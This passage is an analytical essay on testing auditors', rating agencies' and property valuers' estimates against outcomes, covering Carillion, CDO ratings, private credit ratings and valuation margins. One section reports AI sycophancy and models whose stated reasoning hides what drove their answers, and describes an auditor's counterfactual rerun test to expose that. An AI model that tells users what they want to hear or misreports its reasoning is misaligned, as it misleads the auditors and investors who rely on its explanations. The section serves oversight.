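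KPMG may not have had access to these assessments, which the FCA found executives had kept from the board and the audit committee. In the FRC's *Settlement Agreement* (2026), Carillion's former finance director, Richard Adam, admits acting recklessly. He knew of a risk that the auditors lacked information they needed and could be misled about three large contracts. The agreement contains no finding that he was dishonest. A grader can't fault an auditor for not using a hidden document that a proper audit would not have found.

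The FRC's case against KPMG therefore depends on the information KPMG had or should have obtained. KPMG identified risky contracts with more than £600 million at stake but accepted total provisions of £50.1 million. On several large contracts, it accepted cost forecasts that did not fit the contract's track record. Its actuaries thought the pension assumptions were likely to put the liability "at the extreme weak limit", and that moving some of them to the middle of the benchmark range would add at least £200 million to it. Carillion reported an underlying pre-tax profit of £178 million, so by the 5% rule the £200 million was more than 20 times materiality.

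KPMG had told management that its contract estimates were towards the optimistic end of the range. Meehan said that staying there was management's choice, which is a fair reading of the rules for a single estimate. But the FRC also faulted KPMG for not considering whether the estimates together pointed to bias. An auditor who reviews each estimate separately will miss that pattern. If a company has eight unrelated contracts and picks its estimates without bias, the chance that all eight fall in the optimistic half of their ranges is 1 in 256.

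Construction Enquirer's *KPMG hit with record £21m fine over Carillion audit failures* (2023) reports that the FRC fined KPMG £26.5 million for these audits and cut the fine to £18.55 million for cooperation and admissions.

### Judging the work by how it turned out

The FRC's investigators and the MPs knew that Carillion had failed. That knowledge can lead to outcome bias, which means marking down a sound decision because it ended badly.

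Brazel, Jackson and colleagues (2016), in *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism*, tested for this bias among auditors. Supervisors rated a junior auditor who had noticed something odd in a client's figures and investigated it. The versions of the case differed only in whether the investigation uncovered a misstatement. Supervisors gave lower ratings when it didn't. Juniors who consulted their superiors along the way got better ratings, but this did not remove the effect. According to IFAC, the international accountants' federation, the effect persisted even when the supervisors had approved the extra work. Brazel, Gimbar and colleagues (2019), in a replication with the same main title, found the same pattern and tried unsuccessfully to reduce it.

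Here the work was identical, so the outcome was no further evidence of its quality, as it could have been if the rater had seen only part of the work. The bias also discourages auditors from investigating red flags. As Joseph Brazel told NC State (2021), investigating a red flag can put an audit over budget and annoy the client, and most red flags have innocent explanations. If one in ten leads to a misstatement, an auditor who investigates ten of them equally well can expect a worse rating for nine. Later experiments by Brazel and others found that rewarding reasonable investigations that find no misstatement can encourage auditors to follow up red flags, though it can also backfire.

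Some of the findings against KPMG are less open to this bias than others. It is easier to conclude that an auditor lacked "sufficient" scepticism when the company has since collapsed. But the FRC also found that KPMG's team finished some procedures more than six weeks after the audit report and recorded them as done beforehand, which would have been a fault even if Carillion were still thriving.

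The FRC penalises poor audit work even when it has no bad result. In *Sanctions against KPMG and a partner*, it says that failings in the audit of a company's complex supplier arrangements "did not call into question the truth or fairness" of the accounts, so a grader who looked only for misstated accounts would have passed that audit.

Inspecting the reasoning works only if the file accurately records the work done. FRC's *Sanctions against KPMG and others in connection with Regenersis & Carillion audits* reports that a tribunal found two people had a role in creating a false or misleading working paper on goodwill at Regenersis. The working paper described work that nobody had done during the audit, and they used it to mislead the regulator's inspectors.

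### What inspection rates measure

In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the largest audit firms every year and publishes the share of inspected audits with a serious deficiency. For the Big Four firms, the rate was 26% in 2023, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. The 2025 rates by firm were 5% for Deloitte and Ernst & Young, 9% for PwC, 13% for KPMG, 33% for Grant Thornton and 34% for BDO (Flook, 2026).

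The 8% is the share of audits with a serious deficiency, not the share of estimates that were wrong. A serious deficiency means that the auditor signed without enough evidence, which PCAOB (2026) says does not necessarily make the accounts materially misstated. An audit can also pass inspection with a bad estimate if the auditor documented it thoroughly. One weak test is enough to count an audit with fifty sound estimates as deficient, and many deficiencies have nothing to do with estimates. Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* lists problems at Ernst & Young with revenue and income taxes as well as insurance reserves.

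Inspectors also choose which audits and risk areas to examine. The Center for Audit Quality, an industry body, warns that inspection results may not represent a firm's work as a whole or be comparable from year to year.

The drop to 8% may reflect changes at the inspector more than changes in the auditors' work. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) puts the odds of such a fall by chance at 1 in 14,000 and calculates that earlier trends pointed to 14% or 17%. In the meantime, the SEC had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut the PCAOB's budget. The post suggests that somebody removed findings before publication, but describes this as speculation. Better audits or a different choice of audits to inspect could also explain part of the fall, and an outsider can't tell from the published rates how much each contributed.

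### When an AI system produced the estimate

In October 2026 the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the accountants' professional body, issued a practice aid called *AI Considerations for Financial Statement Auditors*. It advises auditors to find out early how far a company relies on AI in its financial reporting, including indirectly through other departments. *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors* (Bacudo, 2026) lists the risks the aid covers: poor data, faults in the model, hallucinations, bias and results that nobody can explain. Auditors should also consider the controls around the system. *AICPA issues AI guidance for financial statement auditors* (Umesh, 2026) adds that they should consider whether the data are accurate, complete, relevant and varied enough. Auditors who use AI themselves remain responsible for the conclusions.

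Most of this extends the usual test of method, data and assumptions. CalCPA, California's accounting society, likewise says that existing standards still largely govern AI in auditing. For the division worth £1,333 million, an auditor would ask which records the system used to forecast £80 million, whether the system or a person chose the 8%, and whether the system gives the same answer when run again. The AICPA has not yet published its more detailed guidance on evaluating audit evidence when a company uses AI.

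That guidance will have to account for how easily AI can produce justifications. AICPA's *Accounting Research & AI* (2026) warns that AI is prone to sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. If a finance director asks a model to support a discount rate of 8%, it will probably write a good memo, and it will probably do the same for 9.5%.

A model's written reasoning can also leave out what determined its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Both models are now old, and multiple-choice questions are very different from impairment tests, so the percentages may not apply here. But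 a company's files contain many similar hints, such as last year's figure or the profit target.

An auditor can reasonably ignore where a figure came from when the evidence supports it and leaves little room for choice. With goodwill, the evidence can support a discount rate of either 8% or 9.5%, so it matters why the system chose one. If it always picks the rate that avoids a write-down, every memo may pass inspection even though the estimates as a group are biased.

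The auditor can run the system again on an altered file, which isn't possible with a person. Suppose the memo says that the 8% came from comparable companies. The auditor changes last year's rate in the file from 8% to 9.5% and leaves the comparable companies unchanged. If the system now proposes 9.3% and cites the same companies, its answer depended on last year's rate, and the memo was wrong about where the 8% came from. The auditor can run this test only if the company has kept the exact inputs and instructions and the same version of the model is still available months later.

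## Credit ratings graded against defaults and against other raters

Credit ratings are easier to test than goodwill, because a borrower eventually pays or defaults and the agencies have counted defaults for decades. But a rating doesn't state a probability of default to compare with those counts. S&P Global Ratings (2025) defines AAA as an "extremely strong" capacity to meet financial commitments. In its yearly study of corporate defaults, S&P Global (2025) describes ratings as its view of the rank order of default risk. If 1% of B-rated companies default in one year and 11% two years later, that doesn't contradict the ratings, as long as companies with higher ratings defaulted less often in both years.

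Analysts therefore score ratings on their order, usually with the accuracy ratio. Suppose an agency lists ten companies from riskiest to safest, and the companies in positions 1 and 4 default. Pairing each of the two defaulters with each of the eight survivors gives 16 pairs. The agency ranked the company in position 1 as riskier than all eight survivors. It ranked the company in position 4 as riskier than six of them and safer than the two in positions 2 and 3. So it ordered 14 of the 16 pairs correctly, and the AUC is 14/16 = 0.875. The accuracy ratio is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order:

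accuracy ratio = AUC − (1 − AUC) = 2 × AUC − 1 = 0.75

A random order scores 0 on average and a perfect one scores 1. Two companies with the same grade count as half right.

Agencies often present the same number as a ratio of areas, called the Gini ratio. They go through the companies from riskiest to safest and plot the share of defaulters found so far against the share of companies examined. In the example, the area between this curve and the diagonal is 0.30. A perfect ranking would give 0.40, so the ratio is 0.30/0.40, which is again 0.75.

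Like any measure of discrimination, the accuracy ratio ignores the level of risk. Suppose the agency had also given probabilities of default, falling in equal steps from 5% for the riskiest company to 0.5% for the safest. Multiplying them all by ten raises the expected number of defaults from about 0.3 to about 2.8, but the companies stay in the same order, so the ratio is still 0.75.

### Corporate ratings since 1981

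S&P's corporate ratings have ranked companies well by default risk. From 1981 to 2024, their average accuracy ratio was 83% for defaults within one year, 75% within three years, 72% within five and 69% within seven. A ratio of 83% corresponds to an AUC of about 0.91. S&P Global expects the decline over longer periods because companies with high ratings have more time to deteriorate. For 2024 alone, the one-year ratio was 89.4%.

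The default rates behind these ratios show how little a grade fixes the level of risk. These are percentages of companies defaulting within a year:

| Rating | Average, 1981–2024 | Lowest year | Highest year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AA | 0.02 | 0 | 0.38 |
| A | 0.05 | 0 | 0.38 |
| BBB | 0.14 | 0 | 0.99 |
| BB | 0.56 | 0 | 4.24 |
| B | 2.93 | 0.25 | 13.84 |
| CCC/C | 26.12 | 0 | 49.46 |

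The average default rate rises with every step down the rating scale. But the rate for B-rated companies went from 0.25% in 2007 to 10.87% in 2009, which is nearly the same as the 10.96% rate for companies in the lowest category in 2021. A bank that needs a default probability for its loan-loss allowance therefore has to combine the rating with its own economic forecast.

Much of the high score comes from easy cases. Of the 130 companies that had a rating at the start of 2024 and defaulted that year, 97 (75%) started in the CCC/C category, where financial trouble is usually obvious. S&P reports that 91.7% of the defaulters were rated CCC+ or below before they defaulted. That figure is higher because it includes companies S&P downgraded during the year, some perhaps only weeks before the default.

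The mix of companies affects the ratio too. S&P's average one-year ratio is 80.4% for financial companies, 80.7% for nonfinancial companies and 82.9% for both groups combined. The combined figure is higher because it also counts pairs made up of one financial and one nonfinancial company. In 2024 the ratio was 86.2% in the United States and 76.8% in emerging markets. A score of 85% on an AI system's own set of borrowers therefore doesn't show that the system is better than S&P. Comparing the two requires ratings of the same companies on the same date.

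Even deciding what counts as a default takes some judgment. About 59% of the defaults in 2024 were distressed exchanges, in which lenders accept new terms from a struggling company. S&P counts an exchange as a default if the company is in distress and lenders get materially less than they were originally promised, so S&P makes the forecast and also decides part of the outcome. The definition matters most for private credit, which is lending by investment funds and other non-bank lenders. Alternative Credit Investor's *Rise in distressed restructurings may have 'deferred' private credit stress* (2026) gives a default rate of 1.6% without distressed exchanges and 4.7% with them, based on Moody's data. Fitch, which follows mostly smaller companies, put the rate at 9.2% for 2025, according to The Star's *US private credit defaults hit record 9.2%* (2026).

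S&P Global reports that corporate defaults fell by 19% worldwide in 2025, and it counted only seven in October 2026. When defaults are this rare, a grader has few failures to learn from.

### AAA securities made from mortgages

Credit ratings failed worst on securities that had a short history, most of it without a recession. To make a mortgage-backed security, a bank pools thousands of home loans and sells slices of the income, called tranches. Losses fall on the lowest tranche first and the top one last. A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) pools bonds or loans and divides the income into tranches in the same way. Many CDOs before 2008 consisted of the riskier tranches of mortgage-backed securities.

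The safety of the top tranche depends on whether the bonds in the pool default together. Take 100 bonds of equal size, each with a 5% chance of defaulting and paying nothing, and a top tranche that loses money only if more than 20 default. If the defaults are independent, the chance of that is about 1 in 50 million. Now suppose house prices have a 4% chance of falling nationwide, in which case half the bonds default, and that otherwise about 3% do. Each bond still has a 5% chance of default, but the top tranche has a 4% chance of a loss.

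According to Nate Silver's *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), S&P put the chance that a AAA-rated CDO would default within five years at 0.12%, but about 28% defaulted, more than 200 times the forecast rate. The ratings also failed to rank these CDOs correctly against companies. The yearly default rates of B-rated companies, five categories further down the scale, add up to only about 18% for 2007 to 2011.

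The ratings look even worse when judged by later downgrades. Pollanen (2026), in *When AAA Satisfies Nothing*, cites the official US inquiry into the crisis, which found that Moody's later downgraded about 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated Aaa in 2006. More than 80% of the Aaa-rated CDO bonds of 2006 and 2007 were eventually downgraded to junk. But a downgraded security doesn't necessarily lose money. Ospina and Uhlig (2018), in *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008*, found that AAA-rated mortgage securities issued by banks without a government guarantee had average cash losses of 2.3% by the end of 2013. For ordinary mortgage securities, how well the ratings did depends heavily on whether the grader counts downgrades or cash losses, but the CDOs did badly by both measures.

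### Analysts who went beyond the model

Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, measured how far a leading rating agency's analysts departed from its main model. For 916 CDOs, they compared the share of each deal that the model would have allowed to be AAA with the share that the agency approved. The difference is the analysts' adjustment. If the model allowed 65% of a $1 billion deal and the analysts approved 77%, another $120 million of bonds would get the top rating, and AAA investors would start losing money once losses passed 23% of the pool instead of 35%.

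The adjustments were often positive and grew over time. Griffin and Tang found that factors the model left out that could have justified the adjustments, such as the skill of the deal's manager, explained little of them. Deals for which the model allowed a small AAA tranche got the largest adjustments, as one would expect if analysts were aiming for a size that the bank could sell. Deals with larger adjustments later suffered more severe downgrades.

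Since all the deals went through the same crisis, this comparison is better evidence about the analysts' judgment than the overall failure rate is. Its weakness is that the agencies also decided the downgrades. If an agency stopped making generous adjustments after 2007, the deals that had benefited most would be downgraded most, even if their losses were no worse. In their insurance study, by contrast, Ding and colleagues tested forecasts against cash payments and found that adding the managers' judgment usually made a model's forecasts more accurate.

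### Whether an AAA rating was possible at all

Pollanen argues that better models and honest analysts could not have rescued the AAA label, because the information available at the time was too weak. Suppose an agency considers 20,000 securities, of which half will survive and half will fail. If it approves all 10,000 sound ones and wants 99.99% of its AAA ratings to be right, it can approve only one of the 10,000 bad ones. It therefore has to approve sound securities 10,000 times as often as bad ones. If *t* is the target and *s* the share of candidates that survive, the general rule is:

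required ratio = *t*/(1 − *t*) × (1 − *s*)/*s*

For a target of 99.9%, which is closer to the record of AAA-rated companies, the ratio is about 1,000. Published models of credit risk typically have AUCs of 0.80 to 0.90. If the scores of sound and bad securities follow bell curves, a model with an AUC of 0.90 that approves one bad security in 1,000 achieves a ratio of only about 100.

The formula is correct, but Pollanen's inputs are open to question. He counts a security as a failure if its rating fell to junk within five years, while the 99.9% comes from companies' default records. No agency promised that 99.9% of AAA securities would avoid a downgrade to junk. If failure meant losing a substantial amount of money, more securities would have survived and the required ratio would be lower.

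The assumption that half would survive also relies on hindsight, since it comes from what happened in the crash. An agency in 2006 had to average over futures with and without a crash. If a crash had a 5% chance, and 20% of the candidates would survive a crash and 98% would survive otherwise, the expected share of survivors is 94%. The ratio required for a 99.9% target then falls from 999 to about 63, which is below the 100 that Pollanen treats as a generous limit.

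A ratio of 100 is not really a limit either. Pollanen says the paper does not estimate a limit, and in the bell-curve model a stricter rule can raise the ratio indefinitely. A model with an AUC of 0.90 can reach 10,000, but only by approving about one in 30,000 of the sound securities. If half the candidates were sound and the model approved 5% of all candidates, about 99% of its approvals would be right. The practical limit therefore comes from rating many securities AAA.

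Pollanen's conclusion is probably still right for many of the CDOs that banks sold, for a simpler reason. A tranche that fails whenever house prices fall nationwide is at least as likely to fail as house prices are to fall nationwide. To rate it 99.9% safe over five years, an agency would have to know that the chance of a nationwide fall in that time was below 0.1%. Seventy years without one could not establish that, because there would be a 49% chance of seeing none even if the risk were 1% a year.

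But the agency could have demanded a larger cushion. In the example with 100 bonds, a top tranche that lost money only after 70 defaults would almost certainly avoid losses in a crash in which half the bonds defaulted. Pollanen accepts that changing the tranches changes what is achievable. Weak information therefore limited how large an AAA tranche could safely be, and the adjustments that Griffin and Tang measured made those tranches larger.

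Pollanen also applies the argument to today's collateralised loan obligations (CLOs), which pool loans to companies, and assumes that 40% of candidates for an AAA rating would succeed. This assumption is hard to reconcile with the record, since no AAA-rated CLO tranche has defaulted. In June 2020, the AAA tranches of 12.5% of the CLOs that reported results failed a test based on S&P's model. The agencies relied on qualitative judgment instead of downgrading those tranches, and none of them has defaulted so far.

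### When agencies disagree

A grader can compare two agencies' ratings without waiting for a default. Morgan (2002), in *Rating Banks*, found that Moody's and S&P gave different ratings to banks and insurers more often than to other companies. He took these splits as a sign of opacity, since outsiders can't easily see the quality of a bank's loans and a bank can change its trading positions quickly. When the agencies disagreed, the lower rating also came from the same agency more often for banks and insurers than for other companies.

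However, raters do not always disagree about opaque securities. CDOs were among the most opaque securities ever sold, and the agencies routinely agreed that they were AAA. The agencies relied on similar data and models, like the panel of property-loan specialists who all used one database.

Agencies can also disagree because they measure different things. S&P rates companies on their likelihood of default, while Moody's also considers how much lenders would lose. Suppose one bond has a 4% chance of default and would then lose 25% of its value, while another has a 2% chance and would lose 60%. The second is less likely to default, but its expected loss is higher (1.2% against 1%). Two agencies could therefore rank these bonds in opposite orders without either making a mistake.

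Companies with two ratings are not a random sample either. *Information Effect of Entry Into Credit Ratings Market* (2012) studied S&P's move into rating insurers, which previously only AM Best had rated. S&P set higher standards than AM Best for a similar grade, and the insurers that sought an S&P rating tended to be better than average for their AM Best grade.

### Private ratings and the regulators' own analysts

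An American insurer that holds a $100 million bond rated BBB must set aside about $1.5 million of capital, less than half the amount for a bond rated BB+ or BB, according to The Royal Gazette's *Ratings understate private-credit investment risk, study finds* (2026). Insurers increasingly hold bonds with private ratings, which an agency shows only to the issuer and a few investors. Small and mid-sized agencies, such as Egan-Jones, KBRA and Morningstar DBRS, issue more than 80% of the private ratings that insurers use, according to Callahan's *Private Ratings in Focus as Private Credit Market Grows* (2025).

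The NAIC, the association of state insurance regulators, has credit analysts in its Securities Valuation Office. In a 2024 report, it examined 109 securities that had switched from that office's grade to a private rating in 2023. About 97% got a higher grade after the switch, and the average difference was 2.74 notches (steps on the rating scale), according to ThinkAdvisor's *Private Asset Graders Might Be Easy Graders* (2024).

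Those figures may reflect which securities were switched more than how lenient the agencies are. An insurer has more reason to try an agency when the regulators' analysts have given its security a low grade. Suppose neither the analysts nor the agencies were biased, each group's grades had a standard deviation of 2.4 notches around the right answer, and insurers switched only when doing so raised the grade. Every security that switched would then move up, by 2.7 notches on average. Noise of 2.4 notches would be a serious problem in itself, but the comparison can't distinguish it from leniency by the agencies.

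KBRA objects that the 109 securities were a small part of the 8,152 with private ratings. Sample size is the lesser problem, since 109 securities chosen at random would have been enough to reveal a gap of nearly three notches. The NAIC withdrew the report to clarify the analysis, which it said people could misconstrue. Its notice is dated May 15, 2025, but The DESK's *Rules & Ratings* puts the withdrawal in August 2024. Fitch, which competes with KBRA for this work, used the figures in December 2024 to argue that some private ratings were too generous, and KBRA accused it of trying to win business from smaller agencies. The withdrawn figures are not enough to settle their dispute.

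Later losses are better evidence. Columbia Business School professors Li, Oh and Ricciardi compared privately rated bonds with publicly rated bonds that had the same regulatory grade. According to KBRA's reply to the study, *Private Credit* (2026), the privately rated bonds later had more impairments but fewer downgrades. This combination suggests that the agencies were slow to react. An impairment is itself an accounting estimate, in which the insurer judges that a loss in value will last, so this test does not rely only on cash losses.

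According to Institutional Investor, the professors estimate that life insurers may need up to $4.5 billion more capital a year. That is just under 1% of the insurers' privately rated bonds, which grew from $46 billion in 2018 to $481 billion in 2025.

Settling the dispute with defaults alone will take a long time. KBRA counts 153 defaults among the 48,123 ratings it assigned from 2011 to 2025, and only 63 of those began as investment grade, meaning BBB− or higher. In its 2026 default study, the ten-year default rate for ratings below investment grade was nearly 18 times the rate for investment-grade ratings. This is good evidence that KBRA ranks borrowers sensibly, but the dispute is about whether its BBB is as safe as another agency's. At S&P's average rate, 1,000 BBB-rated bonds would average 1.4 defaults a year, and at twice that rate they would average 2.8. A year with two defaults is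 almost equally likely at either rate.

Regulators are therefore starting to examine the reasoning behind ratings. In August 2024 the NAIC gave its analysts the power to challenge any rating they did not consider a reasonable measure of risk. The power was due to take effect in January 2026, but KBRA (2026) reports a delay. In a challenge, the insurer and the analysts present their cases, and a group of regulators votes on whether to stop using the rating. The analysts also need an explanation of the rating to inspect, but NAIC (2025) says that a very large number of private ratings lacked the required explanatory report at the previous year-end.

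The dispute continued into late 2026. A June breach of the NAIC's systems forced it to extend its deadlines for private ratings (Recamara, 2026, *NAIC extends private-rating deadlines as it recovers from June ShinyHunters breach*). In September, after insurers admitted mislabelling more than $20 billion of loans, the NAIC defended its supervision in a letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren, citing its ability to challenge private ratings (Claims Journal, 2026, *Insurance Regulators Defend State-Led Model in Reply to Warren*). In October, life insurers were resisting a proposed change to the capital rules for asset-backed securities (St. Clair, 2026, *NAIC proposal hints at wider scrutiny of insurer investments*).

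If the analysts do start removing ratings, their decisions will have the same limits as enforcement releases, and a rating that nobody challenged may still be too high.

### Issuers who choose their rater

Issuers usually pay for their own ratings and can choose the agency, so an agency that is stricter than its rivals risks losing customers. Coffee writes in *Ratings Reform* (2011) that few disinterested observers doubt that inflated ratings and conflicts of interest played a significant role in the 2008 crisis.

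Ratings can be too high on average even if no agency gives in to this pressure, because issuers can shop around for the highest one. An issuer that asks three unbiased agencies, whose independent ratings have a standard deviation of one notch, and publishes the highest gets a rating 0.85 notches too high on average. The effect grows with the spread of the ratings, so it should be largest for opaque securities, as Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) argue in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*. A grader who sees only published ratings would conclude that the agencies were biased, and would need the ratings that issuers turned down to check whether they were.

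### Downgrades that help to cause a default

A rating can also change the outcome it predicts. Suppose a company owes £1 billion, on which the interest is £60 million a year, and has £70 million a year to pay it. Its loan contracts add 1.5 percentage points to the interest rate after a downgrade. A downgrade would raise the interest to £75 million, which the company couldn't pay. If it defaults, the downgrade will look like a good forecast.

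Something similar happened to the insurer AIG on September 15, 2008, when the main agencies downgraded it and its contracts then required it to hand over billions of dollars in extra collateral. The next day the Federal Reserve agreed to lend it up to $85 billion. AIG was already in serious trouble, so we can't tell from this case how much of the damage the downgrade caused.

To isolate the effect of a rating, researchers need downgrades that have nothing to do with the company. *The Real Effects of Credit Ratings* (Almeida, Cunha and colleagues, 2017) finds some by relying on the fact that agencies rarely rate a company above its government. When a government is downgraded, companies with the same rating tend to be downgraded too, even if their own business is unchanged. These companies cut investment and borrowing more than similar companies with lower ratings. This is good evidence that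 a downgrade harms a company, though the study did not measure whether the downgraded companies defaulted more often.

The accuracy ratio counts a default in an agency's favor even if the agency's own downgrade caused it. If a group of companies would have had a 4% default rate without a downgrade and has 6% with one, the downgrade caused a third of the defaults that seem to confirm the agency's judgment. The ratio also counts against the agency when a downgrade prompts a company's owners to put in more money and the company survives as a result.

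## Property valuations graded against sale prices

A building's sale gives a grader a price that somebody actually paid, which goodwill never provides. But the price is a noisy test of the valuation. American bank regulators define market value as "the most probable price" in a fair and open sale (quoted in Deppner, von Ahlefeldt-Dehn and colleagues, 2023, *Boosting the Accuracy of Commercial Real Estate Appraisals*). A valuation therefore estimates the middle of a range of possible prices, and a sale reveals only one of them. That price depends on how many bidders turned up, who negotiated better and how badly the seller needed the money.

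Suppose the gaps between valuations and later sale prices have a standard deviation of 12%. If identical buildings sold on the same day would fetch prices with a standard deviation of 6%, the valuers' error is √(12² − 6²) = 10.4%. If that price variation is 9%, the valuers' error is 7.9%. It is hard to measure how much of the gap comes from each source, because the same building can't be sold twice on the same day.

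Most properties don't sell in a given year, and those that do are not a random sample, because an owner who gets a bid above the valuation is more likely to sell than one who gets a bid below it. Even if valuations were right on average, the properties that sold would tend to fetch more than their valuations.

### Valuations of commercial property

In *How Accurate Are Commercial-Real-Estate Appraisals?*, Cannon and Cole (2011) compared valuations with sale prices for 7,214 American offices, shops, apartment blocks and industrial buildings that large investors sold between 1984 and 2010. The average gap, ignoring its direction, was more than 12% of the valuation. Across a large portfolio, valuations were still off by 4% to 5% on average, whereas independent errors would almost cancel out.

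The shared error was that valuations were well below sale prices in hot markets and well above them in cold ones, with the largest gaps at the peaks and troughs. This is probably because valuers rely on recent sales of similar buildings. If prices are falling by 2% a month, a valuation copied from six-month-old sales will be about 13% too high.

Cannon and Cole explained more than half of the variation in the signed gaps with data such as rents, yields and market growth. The errors therefore had a pattern, but valuers could not necessarily have avoided them, because the data came from the quarter of the sale, two quarters after the valuation. Deppner and colleagues used machine learning and 50 variables to find a similar pattern in American sales from 1997 to 2021. They describe the result as a better understanding of the market after the event, which is easier to achieve than a better forecast.

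The index provider MSCI publishes a yearly comparison of property valuations with sale prices. The latest, *Valuation and Sale Price Comparison Analysis* (Kakka and Vargas, 2026), covers 2,018 sales in 26 countries in 2025, worth $61.2 billion. It uses the last valuation made at least three months before the sale, because a later valuer might have known that a sale was coming. It adjusts that valuation for market growth and for money spent on the building. For example, if a valuer puts a building at 10 million in January, similar buildings gain 3% by July and the owner spends 0.2 million on a new roof, the adjusted valuation is 10.5 million. A sale at 11 million in October then counts as a gap of +4.8%.

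These are the average gaps in selected years, with larger properties counting for more. A plus sign means properties sold for more than their valuations.

| Year | World, ignoring direction | World, signed | US, ignoring direction | US, signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 11.3% | +6.9% | 11.5% | +8.8% |
| 2009 | 10.0% | −2.4% | 13.3% | −10.1% |
| 2021 | 12.3% | +6.4% | 11.0% | +7.5% |
| 2023 | 9.7% | −3.8% | 11.7% | −9.0% |
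| 2025 | 7.6% | +0.1% | 6.8% | −1.9% |

MSCI's *Lighter Transaction Evidence May Not Be the Constraint for Valuations* reports that the typical gap between valuation and sale price, ignoring direction, has stayed near 9% to 10% since 2000, while the signed gap has risen and fallen with the market. Valuations still lag prices after MSCI adjusts for market growth, probably because MSCI measures that growth from valuations. If all valuers are slow to notice a fall in prices, the adjustment will be too small.

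The signed gap of 0.1% in 2025 makes valuations look more accurate than they were, because gaps in opposite directions offset each other. Properties sold for 6.4% more than their valuations in Switzerland and 5.5% less in Canada. Worldwide, prices were above valuations in 22 of the 26 years from 2000 to 2025. Valuers may have been cautious, or they may have been accurate while owners turned down low bids, and the sales data can't be used to tell which. MSCI also excludes any property whose price and valuation differ by 50% or more, which may remove some data errors but also removes the worst valuations. MSCI has an interest in valuations appearing accurate because it sells indexes built from them.

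### The margin of error in English law

English courts have to decide how wrong a valuation can be before the valuer is liable for it. They use a margin of error, or bracket, around the figure that a competent valuer would have reached on the valuation date. In K/S Lincoln v CB Richard Ellis Hotels, a 2010 High Court case, the judge drew three rough margins from earlier decisions, which Estates Gazette (2010) summarises:

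| Property | Margin either side |
|---|---|
| Standard house on an estate | as low as 5% |
| Other, one-off property | usually 10% |
| Property with exceptional features | 15%, or higher in some cases |

A valuer whose figure falls within the reasonable range is normally not liable, even if the method was faulty. In K/S Lincoln, the valuer had negligently left something out, but the court found no liability, partly because the valuations were within that range, according to CMS's *Hotel valuers and investors reminded of risks with complex hotel rent calculations*. Judges have been reluctant to allow a margin far above 15%. Pinsent Masons reports that the High Court refused a 20% margin for a listed building used as a care home.

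A valuation outside the bracket does not automatically make the valuer liable, as the Court of Appeal confirmed in *Rowland Phillip Bratt v Nigel Lawson Jones* (Vos, Baker and Snowden, 2025). The claimant still has to prove that the valuer worked in a way that no respectable body of opinion in the profession would accept. The valuer may, for instance, have been entitled to rely on someone else's information that turned out to be wrong.

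In that case, a developer had the right to buy Bratt's land for 90% of its market value. They could not agree on the price and appointed Jones as an independent valuer. Bratt's surveyor told Jones the land was worth £8 million, the developer's surveyor said £1.77 million, and Jones decided on £4.075 million. Bratt sued Jones. The trial judge put the correct value at £4.747 million, which made Jones's figure 14.15% too low. The judge accepted a margin of up to 15%, so the claim failed, although he was inclined to think that Jones had been negligent about some of the building costs and that this had cost Bratt £495,000.

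The result depended on the choice of denominator. The court divided the gap by the correct value. If it had divided by the valuation, as MSCI does, the gap would have been 16.5%.

Gregson (2026), in *Negligent Valuations and the Margin for Error*, argues that Bratt should have won. In most negligence cases, courts judge how carefully the defendant acted and treat the result only as evidence of that. Under the valuation rule, a valuer who picked a number at random would escape liability if it fell inside the bracket, and two equally careless valuers could be treated differently because one figure was a penny higher. Gregson thinks the rule's advantage of certainty is overstated, because the parties can still dispute the correct value and the width of the bracket. The Court of Appeal also had doubts about the rule, but considered itself bound by an earlier decision.

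### Where the brackets came from

The usual 10% margin started as the opinion of witnesses. According to Vos and colleagues, the judge in a 1977 case, Singer & Friedlander, repeated evidence from two surveyors, one who was the defendants' expert and one who had carried out the disputed valuation. The claimants' advisers agreed, or at least did not object. In several later cases with wider margins, the two sides' experts had agreed on the figure, so the court did not have to examine it.

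*Property valuation variation and the 'margin of error' in the UK* (Crosby, Lavers and Murdoch, 1998) concluded that the courts' margins had no empirical basis and ran counter to the available evidence. That evidence included disagreement between the expert witnesses themselves. *Expert Valuation Witnesses in Australia and the UK* (Crosby, Kincaid and colleagues, 2001) found that opposing experts' valuations differed by an average of 22% in 40 British negligence cases, although experts rarely claimed that the margin should exceed 15%. Even for homes, the average difference was 17%.

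This comparison is weaker than it seems, because two valuations 22% apart can both lie within 15% of a value halfway between them. Each side had also chosen its own expert, as in the Dell case, which widens the gap. Crosby and colleagues also surveyed arbitrators and independent experts, and about 65% thought expert witnesses always or usually fitted their evidence to the client's case.

In MSCI's data, UK valuations since 2000 have differed from later sale prices by about 9% on average. If the gaps follow a bell curve, about 38% of valuations miss the sale price by more than 10%, and 18% miss by more than 15%. Some of those misses come from luck in the sale, which a court would not hold against the valuer. But if much of the gap is the valuers' own error, a 10% bracket excludes many ordinary professional valuations. In *Bratt*, the Court of Appeal treated the width of the bracket as a question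 of fact, so a future court could use data like MSCI's to set it.

### Appraisers who know the agreed price

Comparing valuations with sale prices is a poor test of a valuer's skill if the valuer already knew the price. Cannon and Cole found that the last valuation before a sale exactly equalled the sale price in almost half of cases, because managers had entered the pending sale price in place of a valuation. Cannon and Cole therefore used the valuation from the quarter before.

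In American home lending, appraisers usually know the agreed price when they value a home. After the buyer and seller agree on a price, the buyer applies for a mortgage, and the lender orders an appraisal to check that the home is worth enough to secure the loan. The lender gives the appraiser the sale contract. An appraisal below the agreed price can force the buyer to find more cash or renegotiate, and it may end the sale. An appraisal at or above the price causes no immediate problems.

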